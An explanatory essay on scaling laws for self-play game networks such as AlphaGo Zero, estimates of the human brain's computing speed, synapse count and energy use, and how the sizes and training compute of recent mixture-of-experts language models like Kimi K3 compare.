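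Neumann and Gros used a similar method to find a formula for the best network size. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The networks had fully connected layers instead of convolutions. All had the same depth, but their width ranged from 4 to 256 units. The search ran 300 simulations per move. Neumann and Gros trained each network six times from different random starting weights and calculated Elo ratings from matches among 1,326 versions for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

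They describe each player by a strength γ, defined so that player A's expected score against player B is

γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

A player with ten times the strength of another is rated 400 Elo points higher. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found three relationships, where N is the number of weights and C the training compute:

- γ grows as N^0.88 if every network trains until it stops improving.
- γ grows as C^0.55 if each budget goes to a network of the best size.
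- The best size grows as C^0.62.

The last relationship follows from the other two. If strength grows both as N^0.88 and as C^0.55, then N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), which is about C^0.62. Written out in full, it is

N_best = (C / C₀)^0.62

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The networks that did best at each level of compute followed this line closely. The exponents for Pentago were almost the same, at 0.87, 0.55 and 0.63, although a player may have up to 288 possible moves in Pentago and at most 7 in Connect Four.

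With ten times as much compute, the formula gives a network 4.2 times as large. Each evaluation then takes about 4.2 times as much compute, which leaves enough for 2.4 times as much self-play. The larger budget should therefore go to both a larger network and more games, but mostly to the network. The resulting program would be rated 220 points higher and should score 78% against the earlier one.

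Hex showed a much larger gain of 500 points for the same increase in compute. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but they suggest that the type of game may matter, or that Jones increased the depth of the networks as well as their width. The exact exponents are therefore unlikely to apply to every game. The general pattern has more support, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that the best network size grows as a power of training compute.

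### Were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small?

When Neumann and Gros extended their line for optimal network size to the compute used for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both programs' networks were far smaller than the line predicted. They write that if the formula applies to Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger could have achieved better ratings with the same training compute.

They also point to the programs' training curves, which flattened out long before the end. In their own experiments, the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a larger network and end training well before it stopped improving. By that standard, the last weeks of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used compute inefficiently.

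But applying the formula to AlphaGo Zero means extrapolating a long way. The widest Connect Four network had about 230,000 weights, and the published settings imply that its training took about 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero run took some 30 million times as much. Neumann and Gros warn that Go, chess and shogi have larger boards, more possible moves and different ways of winning, and that the original programs used residual convolutional networks. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), a survey of this kind of research, also says the results may not carry over to chess and Go.

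The difference between convolutional and fully connected networks could by itself reverse the conclusion that AlphaGo Zero's network was too small for its training compute. Each weight adds 722 FLOP to an evaluation in a convolution on a Go board, but only two in a fully connected network. An evaluation by the larger AlphaGo Zero network therefore takes as much compute as one by a fully connected network with 16.6 billion weights. If the best size depends on the compute per evaluation rather than the number of weights, AlphaGo Zero's network may have been too large. Nobody has tested which measure is right for Go.

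A network 100 times larger, with 4.6 billion weights, would also have had far fewer games to learn from. Each evaluation would have taken 100 times as much compute, so the compute used for 29 million games would have produced only 290,000, or about 58 million positions. That is one position for every 80 weights. Larger networks learn more from each position, but it would be surprising if one could learn Go from scratch to a higher standard with so few games.

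Another reason Neumann and Gros give for preferring a smaller network is that it needs less compute during play. In five seconds, the enlarged AlphaGo Zero network could make about 100 evaluations instead of 9,800. They measured the effect of this separately in Connect Four, using fully trained networks of different sizes. Every program had the same compute per move, so the smallest networks could run up to about 100 times as many simulations as the largest.

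Ratings rose with network size only up to a certain size, which was larger when the networks had more compute per move. The best size for playing therefore depends on thinking time and may differ from the best size for training, which depends on the training budget. DeepMind needed a network that could win under match conditions, so the formula based on training compute alone would not have given it the right size.

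### Where larger networks play worse

The formula also fails in some simple games. Neumann and Gros found that in Oware, a traditional game in which players move seeds between pits and capture them, the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. Small and medium-sized networks followed the usual pattern but with lower exponents, 0.75 for size and 0.37 for compute, so the best size grew as C^0.49. Even this slower growth suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small, though by much less than the usual exponents suggest.

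*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found the same reversal in checkers and proposed a cause. Neumann and Gros counted how often each position appeared in the programs' games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies followed Zipf's law, meaning that the nth most common position appeared roughly 1/n times as often as the most common one. The networks evaluated the common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are much harder to analyse than positions near the end.

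In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left. Many different games therefore end in the same small set of nearly empty boards, and these easy positions become some of the most common in the training data. Larger Oware networks evaluated them more accurately than smaller networks but evaluated opening positions less accurately. The largest network's accuracy on openings rose early in training and later fell somewhat, while its accuracy on endings kept improving.

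Neumann and Gros think this happens because the correct judgement of an ending stays the same throughout training, while the correct judgement of an opening changes as the program's play improves. A large network could therefore retain what it has learned about endings but forget some of what it has learned about openings. Forgetting openings makes it lose games, because search can easily solve a simple ending but needs good guidance in the opening.

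The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The pattern is harder to see in checkers than in Oware, and leaving late positions out of the training data does not solve the problem. In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros had attributed the problem to the way the program represented the Oware board. They also reported that large networks learned a similar toy problem well when the program accepted a new network only if it beat the current one. AlphaGo Zero used such a test, but AlphaZero did not.

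If the explanation is right, Go and chess should not have this problem, because their games do not lead repeatedly to the same few endings. A Go game usually ends with many stones on the board, and checkmate can happen while most of the pieces are still in play.

### Game networks after AlphaZero

Later programs moved to larger networks, though by much less than a factor of 100. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, enlarged its network during training. Its main run, described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), began with 6 residual blocks of 96 channels and moved in stages to 10 blocks of 128, 15 of 192 and 20 of 256. This took the network from about 1 million weights to 24 million. Each larger network trained on the games of the smaller one and replaced it after catching up.

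The schedule makes sense because early self-play games are poor whatever the size of the network, and the smallest network could play them with about one twenty-fourth of the compute per evaluation. The best size grows as training goes on, so a single best size for a whole training run is a simplification.

KataGo's networks did not grow steadily after that. Their approximate sizes can be calculated from the block and channel counts in their names. A network with 60 blocks of 320 channels had about 110 million weights. In 2023 a network with 18 blocks of 384 channels replaced it, with only about 27 million weights because most of its layers worked on half that number of channels. A 28-block version from 2024 had about 73 million.

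In chess, the volunteer project Leela Chess Zero began with convolutional networks like AlphaZero's and later switched to transformers, the type of network used in language models. A transformer can directly link any two squares, which suits pieces that move long distances. By 2024 the project's largest transformers had close to 200 million weights. Its developers reported that their best transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than their best convolutional network, even though the transformer took less compute to run.

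A program that does not search can use a larger network because it makes far fewer evaluations per move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's judgements of positions from 10 million human games. The program chose its move by scoring each legal move once, and it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess. It did not search during play, but its training data came from Stockfish, which does. As Neumann and Gros note, its accuracy on chess puzzles also depended strongly on how often each position appeared in training, so the number of weights alone did not determine how well it played.

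The searchless transformer has about 12 times as many weights as AlphaZero's chess network, and KataGo's 28-block network has 1.6 times as many as the larger AlphaGo Zero network. Both increases are small compared with the gap between any of these networks and the brain.

### Compute as a best size and as a ceiling

Even if Neumann and Gros are right about the factor of 100, the resulting network would have 4.6 billion weights, about 1/22,000 of the lower estimate for the brain's synapses, 10¹⁴. If 4.6 billion weights was the best size for the 40-day run, and the best size grows as C^0.62, a network with 10¹⁴ weights would become the best choice only with about 10 million times as much training compute, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

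Compute did not set a strict limit on network size within the range DeepMind considered. The machines could have run a network several times larger than AlphaGo Zero's, but the program would have searched less and trained on fewer games. Compute instead determined the size beyond which a larger network would lose more strength from these reductions than it gained.

Network size has a hard limit because a program must finish at least one evaluation before it moves. At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's self-play machines, a convolutional network with about 450 billion weights, nearly 10,000 times the size of the larger AlphaGo Zero network, would need five seconds for a single evaluation. A network with 10¹⁴ weights would need about 18 minutes, which is 220 times the limit.

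Self-play training would stop working well before the network reached the largest size the compute budget allows. At that size, the budget covers only one evaluation per move, so there is no search for the network to learn from.

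## Computing speed and total training compute against the brain

The brain has millions of times as many synapses as AlphaGo Zero has weights, but the two are much closer in computing speed. During self-play, a machine running the smaller AlphaGo Zero network performed about 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A detailed 2020 study gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that brains do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any figure for the brain in FLOP/s is an estimate that requires translating brain activity into FLOP. One approach is to count a FLOP each time a neuron or synapse could fire. Another is to work out how many FLOP a computer would need to model the brain's cells accurately. The results can differ by many orders of magnitude.

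### Synapses, pulses and operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any mental task that a brain can, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He did not try to find the smallest sufficient number. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but not whether fewer would do.

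Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the signals between the brain's cells. Its central calculation multiplies three numbers:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Pulses arriving at each synapse per second, on average | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP needed to model each arrival | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

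The pulse rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, which assumed averages of 10 to 200 per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but pulses use energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 pulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 per second for the cortex. Recordings from living brains may show higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

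The low figure of one FLOP per arrival assumes that a pulse adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes no multiplication, because a pulse is either present or absent. The high figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications such as the gradual rise and fall of the current after each pulse, for which one earlier estimate allowed 40 FLOP.

A brain model must also include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons, Carlsmith estimates that this takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s if each neuron is modeled as a rectifier like AlphaGo Zero's and updated every 10 milliseconds. The estimate rises to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a simple model of a pulsing neuron and to 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the currents through a cell's membrane. He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary. These estimates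 are as high as those for synapses, even though the brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons, because the model updates every neuron many times per second but updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives.

The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, though Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to add little to the total, mostly because they are slower or less precise.

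Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he puts the probability that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that the experts disagreed, and that the people he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

### Three other ways to estimate the brain's speed

In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith summarises three other methods.

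The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already approximate, then scales up to the whole brain. One image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because such networks did not yet match human vision. He then assumes that classifying pictures takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity and that the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

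Carlsmith calls his figures for the first two of these assumptions "very made-up", and other plausible choices give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Estimates based on the retina vary even more, from 10¹² if the retina only detects edges and motion to 10²⁰ if a deep network has to predict the pulses the retina sends to the brain.

The limit method relies on a law of physics, Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With the brain's roughly 20 watts, a computer could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which would allow about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits. But Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, partly because several of the experts were confident of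 this.

The communication method compares how fast signals move around a brain and a computer. AI Impacts (2015) used traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links a computer can follow through a large random network each second. If each pulse through a synapse counts as one link, the brain manages about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The supercomputers it examined performed about 600 FLOP for each link. A brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But there is no strong reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio, because wires and arithmetic circuits require different resources from nerve fibres and synapses.

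### Dettmers's case for a much higher figure

All these estimates depend on how much biological detail matters. AI Impacts lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants in a workshop on copying brains in software found most plausible. Copying the brain's internal workings is more demanding than performing the same tasks.

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computing speed at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a figure included in Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates. Dettmers objected that multiplying the number of synapses by the pulse rate ignores what happens inside a neuron's dendrites. A strong signal there can set off a local pulse, which amplifies signals in neighbouring branches before they reach the cell body. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network.

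Dettmers therefore gave each type of neuron a filter. For a granule cell in the cerebellum, he assumed three branches on each of four dendrites and five time steps, or 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 values. For a Purkinje cell, a much larger neuron that receives signals from granule cells, he used 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000. He estimated that the cerebellum does almost all the brain's computation. He called the total a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron responds.

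Carlsmith gives an argument, suggested by Dario Amodei, that dendrites add much less computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear step takes ten. Without dendrites, the neuron uses 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of nonlinear steps cannot exceed the number of inputs, so the total FLOP rises by a factor of 11 at most.

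But this calculation assumes that the model already computes something for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate counts only the pulses that arrive. He acknowledges that if dendrites needed updating every millisecond whether or not a pulse had arrived, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total 100-fold or 1,000-fold. Dendrites are probably his largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed to model when neurons fire. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate one neuron, and scaling its compute up to the whole brain gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, though a smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well.

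The brain's energy use is evidence against the large share of computation that Dettmers gives to the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates. On average, a neuron in the cerebral cortex used about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. At that ratio, if the human cortex has 16 billion neurons and the cerebellum 69 billion, the cerebellum uses only about a quarter as much energy as the cortex. The cerebellum could do almost all of the brain's computation only if it used extremely little energy per operation.

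Dettmers and Carlsmith also draw different conclusions from evolution. Dettmers argues that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution must have strongly favored efficient computation, so engineers should not expect to match the brain with much less computing power. Carlsmith notes that evolution had to work with living cells and limited energy, and could never redesign the brain from scratch. He adds that neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so a model might not need to include every one. Pressure to save energy may well have made neurons efficient, but this does not show that the brain uses the most efficient method for every task.

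### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent publications have not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and chooses 10¹⁶ as a convention because it finds no standard estimate of how much computation a brain does. Neither paper's figure comes from new measurements of neurons.

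*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The lower end is 86 billion neurons × 1,000 FLOP × 1,000 pulses per second, and the upper end uses 10,000 FLOP and 2,000 pulses. But these pulse rates are the highest that a neuron's recovery time allows. With Carlsmith's averages of 0.1 to 1 pulse per second, the same formula gives only 9 × 10¹² to 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The paper's separate calculation from the brain's storage capacity gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

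According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the disagreement persists because researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful model needs. They cannot record every pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so they have no complete record against which to test a simplified model.

### AlphaGo Zero against a brain and a lifetime

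AlphaGo Zero's self-play ran at 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the lower end of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. If that range is right, the program could have been anywhere from more than six times as fast as a brain to more than a thousand times slower. Its speed was about one-fifteenth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain.

The natural comparison for training compute is the brain's total computation over years of learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain in Carlsmith's range would perform 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero run took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, including test games. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the assumed speed of the brain.

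| Assumed speed of the brain, FLOP/s | Brain's speed ÷ AlphaGo Zero's | Brain's total over 30 years, FLOP | Time for the brain to equal the 40-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.15 | 10²² | 1,000 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 | 10²⁴ | 10 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,500 | 10²⁶ | 37 days |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 15 million | 10³⁰ | 5 minutes |

AlphaGo Zero's computing speed was much higher in training than in play because many machines generated its training games at the same time. Averaged over 40 days, the training run performed about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. A single machine playing one game was more than a thousand times slower.

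### Why the comparisons are only rough

A Go player uses only part of the brain for the game, and only for part of a lifetime. Suppose a professional studies ten hours a day for 15 years and devotes a tenth of the brain's capacity to Go. If the whole brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about one-sixteenth of the 40-day run. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure.

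The difference in the number of games does not depend on any estimate of FLOP/s. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would finish about 110,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million. But a human player also learns from teachers, books and other people's games, and Silver and colleagues note that this knowledge came from millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero had to discover its knowledge for itself, so its total includes the kind of work that other people had already done for the human player. The 30-year total for the human also leaves out the evolution that produced the brain a child is born with.

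The whole brain's speed also doesn't show how much computation good Go requires. Without search, the larger AlphaGo Zero network used 33 billion FLOP per move and played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in 33 microseconds, far less time than one neuron takes to respond.

A FLOP also differs from a synaptic event in precision. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough to model a pulse arriving at a synapse. Chips like the first TPUs gain speed by using low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers, so some of AlphaGo Zero's operations may not strictly be floating-point operations. These 8-bit operations would be closer to synaptic events than standard FLOPs are.

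A larger problem is that the two totals treat inactive units differently. The figure for AlphaGo Zero includes a multiplication for every connection in every evaluation, even when the sending unit's value is zero. Carlsmith's main estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a pulse arrives. A simulation that updated all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, using one FLOP each time, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By that count, the brain would be about 1,500 to 15,000 times as fast as AlphaGo Zero.

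A computer that reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may still have too little memory to hold a model the size of the brain, or links between chips that are too slow to run it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's storage at about 10¹⁵ bytes, 11 million times what the weights of the smaller AlphaGo Zero network take up at 32 bits each. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

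### Energy

The brain's power use is usually given as 20 watts. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain with 86 billion neurons uses 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, based on the average glucose use per neuron across six species. The total based on glucose measurements in humans is about 6% lower.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a machine with four TPUs. If each TPU and its share of the rest of the machine used 100 watts, a round figure assumed here for illustration, the total was 400 watts, or 16 times the brain's power. A machine that used this much during self-play would have performed about 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. At 25 watts, the brain would manage:

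- 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule if it runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 2.5 times as many as the machine
- 4 × 10¹³ if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 250 times as many
- 4 × 10¹⁵ if it runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 25,000 times as many

The brain is ahead in every case, but at the low end its lead disappears if the machine used less than about 160 watts.

AlphaGo Zero almost certainly used more energy to learn Go than a person's brain uses for everything it does in 30 years. At 25 watts, a brain uses about 6,600 kilowatt-hours in that time. A 2018 estimate put the cost of renting TPUs for the self-play in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run at $35 million, at $6.50 per TPU-hour, which implies 5.4 million TPU-hours. If each TPU drew 100 watts, the self-play used 540,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 80 times the brain's total. The two totals would be equal only if each TPU drew about 1.2 watts.

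### How so few weights can do so much computation

The smaller AlphaGo Zero network can compute at a brain-like rate with only 23 million weights because it reuses each weight many times per second. Each convolutional weight is applied at all 361 board points in every evaluation, so at 4,000 evaluations per second it is used in 1.4 million multiplications per second. Including additions, this comes to 2.9 million FLOP per second for each weight, or 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for the whole network.

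A synapse handles 0.1 to 1 pulse per second on average, so the network uses each weight 1.4 million to 14 million times as often as the brain uses each synapse. But the brain has at least 4.4 million times as many synapses as the network has weights. If modeling one pulse through a synapse takes one FLOP, the brain and the network therefore do roughly the same amount of computation per second.

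## How networks have grown since AlphaZero and what limits them now

In 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville forecast the growth of artificial networks in their textbook *Deep Learning*. They plotted the number of neurons in 20 networks, from the perceptron of the 1950s to an image-recognition network of 2014. Network size had doubled about every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output. Their graph extends this trend to 2056, when artificial networks would have as many neurons as the human brain. They wrote that this would not happen "until at least the 2050s".

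The forecast came with two caveats: new technology might allow faster growth, and a biological neuron may compute something more complicated than an artificial neuron does, which would put the brain further ahead than the graph shows. Artificial networks had been within a factor of ten of mammal brains in connections per neuron for decades, but even the largest networks of the time had fewer neurons than a frog's nervous system.

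Traced back from 86 billion neurons in 2056, the trend gives about 1.1 million units for 2017 and 15 million for 2026. The larger AlphaGo Zero network had 7.3 million units in 2017, more than six times the trend's figure for that year.

### A language model with 2.8 trillion weights

The largest networks today are language models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading ones. Prices are a rough indication of size. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, points out that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for its earlier model GPT-4o, and suggests that this probably reflects the newer model's size. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so the number of weights cannot be calculated from them.

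Other companies publish their models' weights, which makes the size public. Mistral released the weights of its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). MiniMax plans to open-source a model with 2.7 trillion weights (Constantin, 2026, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*). The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its slightly larger Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The release was expected to make Kimi K3 the largest known model with public weights (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*).

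A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 93 layers, according to the company's published description of the model. In each layer, one part (attention) combines information from different tokens, and a second part processes each token separately.

In 92 of the layers, the second part is a mixture of experts, a set of 896 small networks with 3,072 units each. For each token, the layer scores these experts and runs only the 16 with the highest scores, plus two shared experts that process every token. The term "expert" is slightly misleading because nobody assigns each one a subject. Training adjusts the scoring along with the rest of the network.

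With this design, a model uses only some of its stored weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, stores 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token. Other recent models have similar proportions. The figures below come from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, both Chinese developers, and from Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

| Model | Weights stored | Weights used per token | Share used |
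|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

### Counting units and weights

Nearly all of Kimi K3's units are in its experts, so the published settings are enough for a good count:

- The model has 92 × 898 × 3,072 = 254 million expert units, including those in the shared experts.
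- For one token, it uses 92 × 18 × 3,072 = 5.1 million of them.

The weights can be checked in the same way. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of technical data, each layer compresses a token's 7,168 values to 3,584 before passing them to the 896 selectable experts. Each unit in these experts has two sets of 3,584 input weights and one set of 3,584 output weights, or 10,752 in total. The selectable experts therefore have 2.72 trillion weights, 97% of the total Moonshot gives.

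Only one in 56 of these experts runs for each token, and the ones that run hold 49 billion of the 104 billion weights used. The other 55 billion are mainly in the attention parts and the shared experts, which run for every token.

The unit counts for Kimi K3 and AlphaGo Zero are not directly comparable. A language model applies the same weights to every token, much as a convolution applies them at every board point. AlphaGo Zero's 7.3 million units include a separate copy of each unit for each of the 361 points, while Kimi K3's 254 million include each unit only once. The table gives both kinds of count.

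| Measure | AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Kimi K3 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, leaving out copies across the board or text | 20,224 | 254 million | 61–99 billion neurons |
| Units computed for one position or one token | 7.3 million | 5.1 million | – |
| Stored weights | 46 million | 2.8 trillion | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses |
| Weights used for one position or one token | 46 million | 104 billion | – |
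| Input weights per unit, typical | 2,304 | 7,168 | about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the neocortex |
| FLOP for one position or one token | 33 billion | 208 billion | – |

With each unit counted once, Kimi K3 has 17 times as many units as the textbook's trend predicts for 2026, a size the trend would not reach until around 2036. DeepSeek's model is also above the trend. *DeepSeek V4*, a page that reproduces the model's settings, lists 61 layers, each with 384 selectable experts and one shared expert, again with 3,072 units per expert. That makes 72 million units, almost five times the trend.

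So networks have grown faster than forecast, but the forecast date may still hold. The brain has about 340 times as many neurons as Kimi K3 has units, and at one doubling every 2.4 years, networks would reach the brain's number in about 2046. The mixture of experts is also the kind of new technology that the first caveat covers. Kimi K3 uses 5.1 million units for each token, only a third of what the trend gives for 2026.

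Counting each unit once is closer to counting neurons than counting a separate copy for every token, because a neuron is a physical object that exists whether or not it is active. If every copy were counted, the size of the network would depend on the length of the text it was given. A text of 17,000 tokens would take more units than the brain has neurons, and Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

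The gap has narrowed much more in weights. Kimi K3 has 60,000 times as many weights as AlphaGo Zero. The brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has weights, whereas for AlphaGo Zero the ratio was in the millions. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in 4 bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. If each synapse holds only one bit, which is the assumption most favourable to the network, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses hold about nine times as much.

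Weights in a network correspond to synapses in the brain, and the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as large networks in 2022 had weights. Comparing weights with neurons can make this gap seem to have vanished. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, notes that those networks had about 100 billion weights, approximately the number of neurons in the brain, but adds that neurons are much more complicated than units.

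### What training costs

A language model's training compute is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each weight takes two FLOP when the network processes a token, and learning from the token triples this to six. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention parts, which become significant in long texts.

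DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, so this stage took at least 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion = 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 34,000 times as many weights as the larger AlphaGo Zero network, but its training took only about 30 times as much compute. AlphaGo Zero's training took a lot of compute for the network's size because weight sharing meant using each weight many times per position, and the training games had to be generated through self-play, whereas people have already written most of a language model's training text.

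For a fixed budget C, a developer can choose a larger N or a larger D. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred language models of different sizes and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each weight. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, outperformed a 280-billion-weight model that had used about the same compute on far less text. Substituting D = 20N into the formula gives

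N_best = √(C / 120)

so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a tenfold increase in weights. AlphaGo Zero's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP would have been the right budget for a language model with about 52 billion weights, more than 1,000 times the size of the network DeepMind trained with it.

Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but a mixture of experts seems to need more text for each weight it uses. A rough estimate in a comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the best ratio at perhaps 240 tokens per used weight when a model uses one weight in 32, compared with 40 for a dense model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 650 tokens per used weight, and V4-Flash on about 2,500.

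### How far a mixture of experts loosens the limit

A dense network with 10¹⁴ weights, the lower estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per weight. A network of the same size that used only one weight in 32 for each token, and trained on 240 tokens per weight used, would need 7.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens and 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 85 times less compute.

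That is still 23 times as much text as DeepSeek used, and developers have few sources of good text left that could add this much. With only 32 trillion tokens, the compute would fall to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest known training run, but there would be only about ten tokens for each used weight. A company could probably afford to train a network this large, but it probably wouldn't have enough text to make good use of the weights.

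A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory. The computer has to store every expert because the next token may use any of them. To use its chips efficiently, a company processes tokens from many users together, and different tokens use different experts. If the network chose experts at random, a batch of 256 tokens would use about 99% of the experts in each layer.

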